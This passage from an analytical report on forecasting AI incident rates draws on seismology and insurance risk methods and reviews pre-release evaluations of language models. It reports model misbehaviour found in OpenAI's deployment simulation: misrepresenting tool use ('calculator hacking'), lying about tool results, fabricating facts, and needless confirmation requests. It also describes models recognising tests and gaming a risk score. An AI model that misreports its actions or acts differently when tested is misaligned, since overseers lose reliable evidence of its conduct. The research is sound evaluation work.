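|---|---|---|
| Median loss per incident | $1.8 million | $2 million |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $10 million | 3.9% | 11% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $100 million | 0.05% | 1.2% |
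| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | 0.0005% | 0.12% |

Typical incidents are similar in both columns, but the chance of a loss above $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage, differs by a factor of 250.

A small record of losses is not enough to determine which column is right. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of losses above the threshold. With 20 losses and an estimate of 0.5, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 1.16. The lower end implies a maximum loss of about $7 million, while the upper end implies an infinite average loss. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 225 losses. Lowering the threshold would bring in more losses, but the tail formula is less accurate for ordinary losses than for extreme ones.

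Cornell faced the same problem and wrote that there were too few data to confirm any distribution for the largest earthquakes. Physics helps seismologists somewhat, because the size of a fault limits the magnitude of its earthquakes. AI losses have no such obvious limit, although an insurer can cap its own share in the policy.

Todowede's results show how quickly the uncertainty grows even with detailed engineering data. The study combined different assumptions in 324 ways. The middle 90% of the results covered a 19-fold range for drops below 49.5 Hz and a 238-fold range for drops below 48.8 Hz. Only one event in about 12 years reached the deeper level. A single event in that time is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.002 to 0.46 a year. (The paper gives the upper limit as 0.25, which is too low for a 95% interval.)

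### Harms that nobody has observed

A curve fitted to past losses covers only the kinds of harm that produced them. For catastrophes without precedent, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. For each scenario, the expected loss is

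events per year × average loss per event

The organisers add these figures to the expected losses from kinds of events that have already happened. They then publish the scenario and the estimates, and start again with a new scenario.

The model for this is a US programme for terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The programme asked mainly about losses, not about how likely the attack was, so it is a precedent for estimating severity. The frequency of an unprecedented AI catastrophe is probably harder to estimate.

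The main argument for the method is that leaving out a scenario amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Carpenter and colleagues cite what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. If a scenario occurs on average once in 1,000 years and causes an average loss of $50 billion (invented figures), leaving it out lowers the estimated yearly loss by $50 million. Writing scenarios can also reveal ways to prevent the harm, which may be useful even if the probability estimates are poor. Because the underwriters estimate the risks of scenarios that other people wrote, they are freer to conclude that a frightening one is very unlikely.

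The objection is that the result depends almost entirely on what the experts believe. If one underwriter puts the frequency at once in 1,000 years and another at once in 100,000 years, the ordinary average is about once in 2,000 years, and 99% of it comes from the first underwriter. The geometric mean, which treats the two more evenly, is once in 10,000 years. The organisers' choice of average would change the estimated risk fivefold, and there have been no events to test either average against.

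Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the underwriters' estimates are not checked against reality. Their model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average to zero, so the errors make the result noisier without pushing it up or down. This assumption would fail if the underwriters had all read the same alarming or reassuring literature. The paper also proves that ignoring scenarios underestimates risk, but it measures the error against the underwriters' own estimates, so the proof does not show that those estimates are closer to the truth. In the example above, leaving out the scenario understates the risk by $50 million a year, while an estimate of three times the true risk overstates it by $100 million.

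The paper considers this danger and relies on sceptical underwriters to correct exaggerated scenarios. In that part of the model, the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined catastrophe grows, which seems doubtful because they know least about the largest catastrophes. The method is more convincing for finding missing risks than for measuring them.

The paper's frequencies are per year and do not depend on how much people use a system. For a planned deployment, organisers could get more useful estimates by giving the underwriters an exposure plan and asking for a frequency under that plan. They could also ask for exceedance probabilities, the chances that losses exceed stated levels. The paper assumes that the average loss is finite, which a very heavy tail would rule out, but exceedance probabilities exist even then.

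### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of accidents that had rarely or never happened. Their method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, splits an accident into smaller failures and combines the estimated probabilities of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a 1975 US study of reactor safety.

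The method works best when engineers know how often each component fails. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI models do not divide into such components, that retraining can change their behaviour, and that a capable system may find new ways to fail. It therefore recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

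How useful a band is depends on where it falls. If the hazard is 1 to 10 serious incidents per billion sessions, the chance of at least one in a year of flat use is between 45% and 99.8%, which gives a developer little guidance. If the hazard is 1 to 10 per trillion, the chance is between 0.06% and 0.6%, which is precise enough to show a regulator that it is below a 1% limit.

Breaking a catastrophe into steps also requires assumptions about how the steps are related. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if one underlying skill determines whether all five succeed. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, even though an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at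 others. Including these relationships takes a lot of work, since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs, and each added estimate is itself uncertain.

Jackson and colleagues also describe most current risk models as snapshots that assume attackers and defenders stay the same. They suggest updating a model when something important changes, such as the release of a more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates. Developers' tests do not measure many of the inputs a risk model needs, so modellers turn to expert judgement. Some have used language models as simulated experts, which is circular when the risk comes from language models. The team calls for tests built around specific scenarios and for studies that check one part of a risk model at a time. For example, researchers could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the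 figure in the risk model.

The most serious gap is the lack of outcomes to compare with forecasts. Analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened. Lists of scenarios are also incomplete, so many of the resulting estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a deployment is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

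Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models, because the same precaution may reduce risk the most in all of them even when their estimates of total risk differ. Exposure plans can be compared in the same way. In the invented example, doubling use each quarter produces 3.75 times as many expected incidents as flat use, whether the hazard is 2 or 20 per billion sessions, as long as the hazard per session is the same under both plans.

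## Earthquakes caused by fluid injection as a precedent

Oil companies in the central United States pump salty wastewater deep underground, and since 2009 this has caused thousands of earthquakes. Operators and regulators can cut the pumping at any time, so seismologists forecast the earthquakes expected under a given injection plan, as an AI forecaster would forecast incidents under a given release plan. Many of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

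### From injection to earthquake

Oil wells in Oklahoma bring up large amounts of salt water, which companies pump back into a layer of porous rock about 2 km down. Pressure spreads quickly through this layer and then slowly into the harder rock below, where the earthquakes start. Faults in that rock were already under strain, and friction held them in place. Higher fluid pressure pushes the two sides of a fault apart, which weakens the friction and lets the fault slip.

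Small increases in pressure are enough to trigger earthquakes. Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback (2018), in *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas*, modelled 809 wells and calculated that pressure at earthquake depth almost never rose by more than 3,000 pascals a month, about 3% of atmospheric pressure.

Hill, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation and optimization of induced seismicity using physics-based forecasting*, turn this chain into an equation for the earthquake rate at each location:

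*R* = (stressing rate)² × 10^(Σ − *bM*)

The exponent has two parts, which have separate counterparts in an AI forecast.

| Term | Meaning | Closest AI quantity |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | Expected earthquakes per month of magnitude *M* or more | Intensity of incidents above a given severity |
| Stressing rate | Monthly rise in the stress that pushes a fault towards slipping | Exposure |
| 10^Σ | How readily the site responds to stress | Hazard per use |
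| 10^(−*bM*) | How much rarer large earthquakes are than small ones | Chance that an incident passes a given severity |

The stress here is the *Coulomb stress*, which rises when the force along a fault increases or when fluid pressure offsets the force clamping it shut. Σ is the *seismogenic index*, which is higher at sites with more faults or faults closer to slipping. An increase of one unit means ten times as many earthquakes for the same stressing rate. The index varies by about 1.5 units across the Raton Basin, which Hill and colleagues studied, and by about 2 units across the Oklahoma–Kansas area, a hundredfold difference in the number of earthquakes for the same stressing rate.

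To estimate the index, analysts divide the number of past earthquakes near a location by the sum of its squared monthly stressing rates, then adjust for the smallest magnitude counted. The division is the same as dividing incidents by exposure. If two places each had 10 earthquakes but the second had twice the stressing rate every month, the second had a quarter as many earthquakes per unit of squared stressing rate, and its index is 0.6 lower.

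The square comes from observation and is not a general law of physics. Langenbruch and colleagues compared the pressure increases where earthquakes occurred with those at 25,000 points across the region. About 90% of the monthly increases were below 1,000 pascals, but they accounted for only 15% of the earthquakes. Studies of some geothermal and fracking sites have found that the number of earthquakes rises in direct proportion to pressure. In the exposure regression described earlier, the exponent would be 2 for Oklahoma and 1 for those sites.

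If the earthquake rate scales with the square of the stressing rate, operators can reduce the number of earthquakes by spreading injection out. When two wells each add one unit of stressing rate at the same location, the earthquake rate there is proportional to 2² = 4. If the wells are far enough apart to affect separate locations with the same index, the total rate is proportional to 1² + 1² = 2.

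### Five plans for the Raton Basin

The Raton Basin, on the border of Colorado and New Mexico, has 29 disposal wells and had a magnitude 5.3 earthquake in 2011. Hill and colleagues calibrated the index on injection and earthquakes from November 1994 to July 2016, then compared the model's forecasts with earthquakes up to July 2020. The forecasts used the actual injection from those four years, so the comparison tests how well the model predicts the ground's response to injection, not whether anyone could predict the operators' plans.

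The forecast closely matched the observed earthquake rate, but this is only moderately strong evidence. The team shows the match on a graph without scoring it. They also chose the permeability of the deep rock to fit observed earthquake rates, and they do not say whether they excluded the test years when doing so.

The researchers then calculated the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more between mid-2022 and mid-2027 under five injection plans. The last column gives the expected number of such earthquakes under each plan, calculated from that probability with the Poisson formula.

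| Plan | Injection over the five years | Chance of magnitude 4 or more | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at May 2022 rates | 75% | 1.4 |
| Economic | Rises from 300,000 to 375,000 m³ a month | About 75% | 1.4 |
| Safety | Same total as business as usual, divided differently among wells | 71% | 1.2 |
| Reduction | Falls by 70% or 80% (the paper gives both) | 45% | 0.6 |
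| Shutdown | Stops at once | 30% or 35% (the paper gives both) | 0.4 |

The chance of an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more is about 15% under business as usual and 5% after a shutdown. The 35% figure fits these numbers better than 30%, because the model assumes the same ratio of magnitude 4 to magnitude 5 earthquakes under every plan.

Even an immediate shutdown leaves more than a quarter of the expected earthquakes, because pressure from earlier injection is still spreading. This pressure also limits the "Safety" plan, which moves the water to better locations. The plan cuts the expected number of earthquakes by only 11% when the model includes past injection, compared with 46% when it doesn't. An operator who waits for decades of data before choosing the best locations therefore loses much of the benefit.

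For the "Economic" and "Reduction" plans, the team set the acceptable risk first and then looked for the largest injection that would meet it. They divided the expected number of earthquakes for that risk among locations and months, which gave each location a maximum stressing rate, lower where the index is high. They then calculated the injection rates using *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of limits. Finally, they recalculated the risk for the whole basin and adjusted the limits until it was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. The "Economic" plan uses only 12 of the 29 wells, spread across areas with a low index, and disposes of about 1.1 million m³ (6%) more than business as usual.

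A developer could divide up use in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that it accepts a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year, which corresponds to an expected count of 0.105. Its chatbot causes 0.1 serious incidents per billion sessions, and its autonomous agent causes 2. If customers want 600 million chatbot sessions, these use up 0.06 of the 0.105, and the developer can permit about 23 million agent sessions. Since incidents here are proportional to use, the expected count depends only on how many sessions each product gets, and spreading the sessions out doesn't lower it.

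The first results from the Raton Basin suggest that the five-year forecast may be too low. Hill and colleagues' text mentions two earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more by September 2023, but their map shows three. They note that the two fell within the area of elevated hazard. But at a constant rate of 1.4 earthquakes per five years, the chance of at least two in the first 16 months is only about 5%, and of at least three, 0.6%. If one of the earthquakes triggered another, the count is less surprising than these figures suggest.

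### Oklahoma after the cuts

Oklahoma is a larger test, because injection there fell by about half after 2015. Oil prices had dropped, and in early 2016 regulators called for a 40% cut in injection in the most active areas. In *How will induced seismicity in Oklahoma respond to decreased saltwater injection rates?* (2016), Langenbruch and Zoback predicted a large fall in earthquakes by the end of that year. They expected about 250 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in 2017, according to Live Science's *Scientists Pinpoint How to Calm Oklahoma's Human-Made Quakes*. In 2018, Langenbruch and colleagues published forecasts for the next three years. *Oklahoma's coordinated response to more than a decade of elevated seismicity* (Murray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) gives the observed counts.

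| Year | Forecast, magnitude 3 or more | Observed in Oklahoma |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (peak) | | 901 |
| 2016 | | 619 |
| 2017 | 250 | 302 |
| 2018 | 190 | 195 |
| 2019 | 130 | 65 |
| 2020 | 100 | 39 |

The forecasts were right about the direction and close for the first two years, then much too high. The 2018 forecasts also cover southern Kansas, which the observed counts leave out, but there would have to have been 65 earthquakes there in 2019 to close the gap. The forecasts assumed that injection would stay at its March 2018 level. An analyst would have to rerun the model with the actual injection to learn whether the model or the injection assumption was wrong.

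Another difficulty is that operators changed the depth of injection as well as the volume. From 2015, regulators required companies to plug the bottom of many wells with cement, so the water entered shallower rock. In *Reduced injection rates and shallower depths mitigated induced seismicity in Oklahoma*, Skoumal, Barbour and colleagues (2024) found that the model fits earthquake rates best when it counts only the water injected into the lower part of the layer. Without the plugs, the 2024 earthquake rate would have been about 4.4 times higher, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma*. Langenbruch and colleagues' model spread the injection evenly over the whole depth of the layer, so it could not separate the effect of depth from that of volume.

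Large earthquakes were harder to forecast. In a Comment on the 2016 paper, Goebel, Walter and colleagues (2017) argued that other plausible settings would raise the chance of a moderate earthquake in 2017 from 37% to 80%. The dispute was about how quickly the earthquake rate declines once injection falls. In the 2016 model, the rate declines in proportion to 1/*t*^*p*, where *t* is time. Langenbruch and Zoback used *p* = 2, so the rate drops to 25% of its earlier value when *t* doubles. With Goebel and colleagues' lowest value of *p*, 1.2, it drops only to 44%.

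In their *Response to Comment* (2017), Langenbruch and Zoback showed that earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in early 2017 were about 75% below 2015 levels, which supported the faster decline. They also gave a 30% chance of no earthquake of magnitude 5 or more from 2017 to 2022. Murray and colleagues' record, which runs to October 2022, contains none in that period. The 2018 model had put the yearly chances of such an earthquake at 32%, 24% and 19% for 2018 to 2020, which implies a 42% chance of none in those three years. The absence of these earthquakes is consistent with both forecasts but would also fit a model with half the risk.

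### Maps based on last year's earthquakes

USGS took the simpler approach of assuming that recent earthquake rates would continue, without using injection data, for the one-year maps described in its *2018 One-Year Model*. The 2016 map showed a 5–12% chance of damaging shaking in north-central Oklahoma and southern Kansas.

The map was good at predicting where earthquakes would happen. *2017 One‐Year Seismic‐Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States* (Petersen, Moschetti and colleagues, 2017) reports that all 21 Oklahoma earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in 2016 fell in the highest-hazard area. This was a fairly easy test, because the area was large and earthquakes there tend to recur in the same places. The map overestimated the overall rate, since all five of the areas it highlighted had fewer earthquakes in 2016 than in 2015. Two, in northern Texas and northern Arkansas,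 had none of magnitude 2.7 or more.

Petersen and colleagues also checked the probabilities using area instead of time. If every point in the zone had a 5–12% chance of damaging shaking during the year, then about 5–12% of the zone should have had it. They estimated that earthquakes of magnitude 4.7 or more caused damaging shaking in 5.5% of the zone, with a range of 2.8% to 17%. This supports the map, although they calculated the shaken area from a model and describe the check as informal.

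Using injection data appears to improve forecasts. Langenbruch and colleagues found that their model did better than one based on the previous year's earthquakes. Rubinstein, Barbour and Norbeck (2021), in *Forecasting induced earthquake hazard using a hydromechanical earthquake nucleation model*, reached the same conclusion with a different physical model.

### How long earthquakes continued

Three of Oklahoma's four earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 2009 and 2021 struck in 2016, the year after injection and small earthquakes peaked. Murray and colleagues cite a study that found earthquakes tracked injection most closely at a delay of 300 days. In some places the delay between peak injection and peak earthquakes reached 10 years, which Langenbruch and colleagues attribute to pressure arriving from distant wells. Norbeck and Rubinstein conclude in *Hydromechanical earthquake nucleation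 model forecasts onset, peak, and falling rates* (2019) that the delay is longer where stress builds more slowly, so a single figure for the whole region would be misleading.

Stanford University announced in 2016 that earthquakes would return to their historical level in about five years, according to the model. By 2021 the yearly count had fallen 97% from its peak, but it was still 29, compared with a historical level of about 2. A magnitude 5.1 earthquake struck near Prague, Oklahoma, in February 2024. The Oklahoma Geological Survey's *Seismicity Bulletin* (2025) lists two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more for May 2025 alone.

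Large earthquakes may also decline more slowly than small ones. Pollyea, Chapman and colleagues (2019) calculated in *High density oilfield wastewater disposal causes deeper, stronger, and more persistent earthquakes* that dense wastewater can keep sinking and raising the pressure below a well for more than 10 years after large cuts in injection. In north-central Oklahoma, a greater share of earthquakes are large at those depths than at shallower depths.

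Shcherbakov (2024), in *A Stochastic Model for Induced Seismicity at the Geothermal Systems*, writes the delayed response as a weighted sum of past injection. With *x* for exposure and a constant hazard per use *h*, an AI version would be

λ(*t*) = *h* × ∫ *G*(*t* − *s*) *x*(*s*) d*s*

where the integral runs over all past times *s*. The function *G* gives the weight of past use, for instance *G*(*u*) = (1/*a*)e^(−*u*/*a*) if the average delay is *a*. Shcherbakov adds a second term for aftershocks, in which each earthquake temporarily raises the rate of new ones. At the Geysers geothermal field in California, versions with the weighted sum fitted better than the alternatives tested.

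AI harms can be delayed too. Code with a security flaw stays in use after its developer withdraws the model that wrote it, and fake videos continue to circulate. Suppose a system has long caused 10 incidents a month with an average delay of three months (invented figures), and the developer shuts it down. Another 30 incidents will follow, about 8.5 of them in the first month and 1.6 in the sixth. A forecast that multiplied current use by the hazard would give zero. Reporting delays would add to the lag.

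### Rules for cutting back

Some operators state in advance how they will respond to earthquakes. *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity* describes a traffic light protocol, in which a network of sensitive seismographs monitors a site and the operator changes the injection when earthquakes increase. Typically, the operator may continue after small earthquakes, but must reduce injection after larger ones and stop after the largest. A forecaster can put such a rule into a simulation, but not a developer's promise to pause until it is confident in its safeguards. Earthquakes respond to injection with a delay, so they may grow after the operator stops, which limits what the rule can achieve.

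At Groningen, a gas field in the Netherlands, the earthquakes were caused by extraction rather than injection. Removing gas lowered the pressure, and the rock compacted and strained nearby faults. For each proposed production plan, the field's operator calculated the risk in steps, from gas volumes to earthquakes, shaking, building collapse and deaths. The Dutch government could then compare plans with a safety limit, a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year for any individual. The government cut production repeatedly and ended it in October 2023. An AI forecast that predicted only the number of incidents would match the step from gas volumes to earthquakes and leave out the resulting harm.

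### What carries over to AI

The most useful practice for AI developers to copy is making a separate forecast for each plan, including one in which use stops at once. The forecast for that plan estimates how many incidents a developer can no longer prevent by limiting access. Developers can also calibrate their forecasts on one period and test them on a later one, if they record actual use.

A few events may be enough for rough comparisons. Langenbruch and colleagues consider the index at a location usable after two earthquakes. The standard error from a count of two is about 0.3 units, or a factor of two. That is small compared with the hundredfold range between sites. If AI systems differ as widely, a few incidents could separate the most dangerous from the safest.

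Conditions underground are much more stable than those around an AI system. Oklahoma's index maps looked nearly the same whether the team calibrated them with data to the end of 2014 or 2017. Over longer periods, *Growth and stabilization of induced seismicity rates during long-term, low-pressure fluid injection* finds that the number of earthquakes per unit of fluid changes at long-running sites. But AI developers can change the equivalent rate within weeks. In the self-harm case described earlier, the fall in bad replies from 60% to 8% is equivalent to a drop of 0.9 units on the seismogenic index, more than half the range across the whole Raton Basin. AI systems also face attackers who look for ways around safeguards, and fluid injection has no equivalent.

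Seismologists have far better records than AI forecasters do. State regulators collect monthly injection figures for each well. Oklahoma's network has detected essentially every earthquake of magnitude 2.2 or more since mid-2014, so the reporting probability for those earthquakes is close to 1. No AI incident record has a known severity threshold above which reporting is nearly complete. Earthquake counts still depend on the catalogue. For 2017, Murray and colleagues count 302 Oklahoma earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, while USGS counts 429.

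The biggest obstacle to applying this precedent to AI is that the distribution of AI incident severity is unknown. Langenbruch and colleagues forecast 190 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more for 2018 and a 32% chance of one above magnitude 5. These figures imply that *b*, which describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases, is about 1.35, so earthquakes are about 22 times rarer with each unit of magnitude. If *b* were 1, the same 190 earthquakes would imply an 85% chance of one above magnitude 5. Seismologists can estimate *b* from thousands of earthquakes, but AI forecasters have no comparable rule for converting a count of minor incidents into the chance of a catastrophe. They could forecast minor incidents precisely and still know almost nothing about that chance.

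## Estimating the hazard per use before release

Before release, a model has no incidents or exposure, so its developer cannot calculate a hazard per use from them but can measure how often the model misbehaves in tests. Two recent methods use these measurements to estimate the rate in real use. One extrapolates from the riskiest test prompts to rarer and riskier ones, and the other replays old conversations with the new model.

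### Elicitation probabilities

A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If this probability is 1 in 100 for one query and 1 in 10 million for another, a test that collects a single answer to each will probably show two refusals. Measuring the probabilities reveals the difference before either query causes harm.

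Suppose users send *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and get one answer to each. The chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

When the probabilities are small, this is close to 1 − e^(−(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)), which is the Poisson formula again. The hazard per query is therefore the average elicitation probability. A few very risky queries can account for most of this average, and a small test set will probably miss them.

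To estimate how risky the missing queries are, the team converts each probability into a score that rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share *S* of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds:

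ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

(The paper prints log *n* − *b*, which has the wrong sign.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. The maximum of many independent values usually approaches one of three distributions. One of them, the *Gumbel distribution*, has a tail of this shape and corresponds to ξ = 0 in the generalized Pareto distribution described earlier. The team justifies choosing the Gumbel by a loose analogy with how language models' errors shrink during training, so the main evidence for the choice is how well the forecasts work.

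A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, which is two-thirds in this invented example.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured on 1,000 queries |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured on 1,000 queries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
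| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the line holds across the whole extrapolated range, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 per million. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would have a 0.13% chance of showing the behaviour, compared with 73% for a million queries. About 92% of the hazard comes from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, so nearly all of the estimate depends on the extrapolation.

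### How well the extrapolation works

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A Claude model trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each topic. For four Anthropic models, the team fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests the behaviour was producing one exact harmful sentence, because the team could compute the chance of that from the model's word probabilities without sampling.

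When the team forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The table compares this method, which fits a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities, with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all of them. The errors are averaged on a logarithmic scale, then converted to factors.

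| | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average error was a factor of 50, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The errors averaged less than 2 percentage points because most of the probabilities were very small, but small probabilities matter when a model answers billions of queries.

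In a more realistic test, the team sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The average error for the riskiest query fell to a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities in this test were higher, which limits how large the error can be.

All of these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, but the test set may lack a rare and dangerous kind of query that real users send. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method to forecast replies that began with an offensive word, using real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The forecast for the riskiest message was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a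 factor of about 60.

Jones and colleagues had far fewer underestimates, perhaps because every query on a topic came from the same instructions, which left less room for unusual kinds of query. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the method tends to overestimate when nothing is missing because the top test scores are, on average, rarer than their rank suggests, so the fitted line rises too quickly.

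Fitting the line better cannot reveal a kind of query that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its riskiest scores fall closer to the line. On the toxic messages, a light version of this training cut the squared error to about a third and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 test sets. They have tested this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

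*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a more precise way to measure a single rare probability, and such measurements could be used to fit the line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts an exceedance probability, the chance that at least one of *n* queries has an elicitation probability above a chosen level. Estimates from 30% of its 7,725 queries closely matched the results for the rest. However, the queries consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. If paraphrases of the same question fell on both sides of the split, the test was easier than forecasting for new questions.

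### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method, *deployment simulation*. The team takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. A language model then grades each reply for known kinds, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the team grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the rates.

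The main test covered 20 categories of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Some categories were forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The team also made forecasts in hindsight for earlier GPT-5 models, and used about 1.3 million conversations in total. This table shows the number of bad replies per 100,000 for six of the categories.

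| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median forecast error as a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors as roughly ten times that. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

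The replay was better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Those tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover nine of the categories. Over three releases, the real rates in these categories changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the usual tests in 7 (54%). But three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content, for which they found no bad replies from any version and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay's lead shrinks to 9 correct predictions against 7, out of 10. Across all 20 categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

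The replay did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this distinction, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. The replay's forecasts are also only a rough guide to which way a rate will move. In eight categories, it predicted a change of at least a factor of 1.5 from GPT-5.2's measured rate, and in three of those the real rate moved in the opposite direction.

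The timing also weakens the evidence a little. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, which it says was just before the release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The first forecasts did not clearly beat the usual tests (*p* = 0.13). The revised ones did, with *p* = 0.047 after the team corrected an error it found after seeing the results. Neither set clearly beat the "no change" forecast.

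### Where the errors came from

A replay can give a wrong estimate because its software and tools differ from those that real users get, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample was taken. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from both GPT-5.4 users and GPT-5.2 users.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own traffic, against its real rate | The replay environment |
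| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The conversations |

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and reports that it has since fixed this. If the fix works, later forecasts should have fewer extreme errors, but the team has not yet shown this with a new release.

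The factor of 2.5 applies to successive versions of one chatbot, used for similar purposes a few months apart. It could be much larger for a model that can do new kinds of work. In a typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions after launch. The team concludes that replaying only the most recent conversations might reduce the error.

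An advantage of testing models on real conversations is that they rarely recognise the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests. Conventional tests would underestimate the hazard from a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

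### The smallest rate a replay can measure

OpenAI estimates that its experiments can detect misbehaviour at rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be found, because reviewers may overlook a single example. The team assumed that reviewers auditing about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds, each would have to occur in about 1 in 35,000 conversations for the team to be 95% sure of catching them all. At that rate, each kind would be expected to appear 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

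The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. A similar audit before the release of GPT-5.1 would have caught calculator hacking, but the team ran this check in hindsight, and it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

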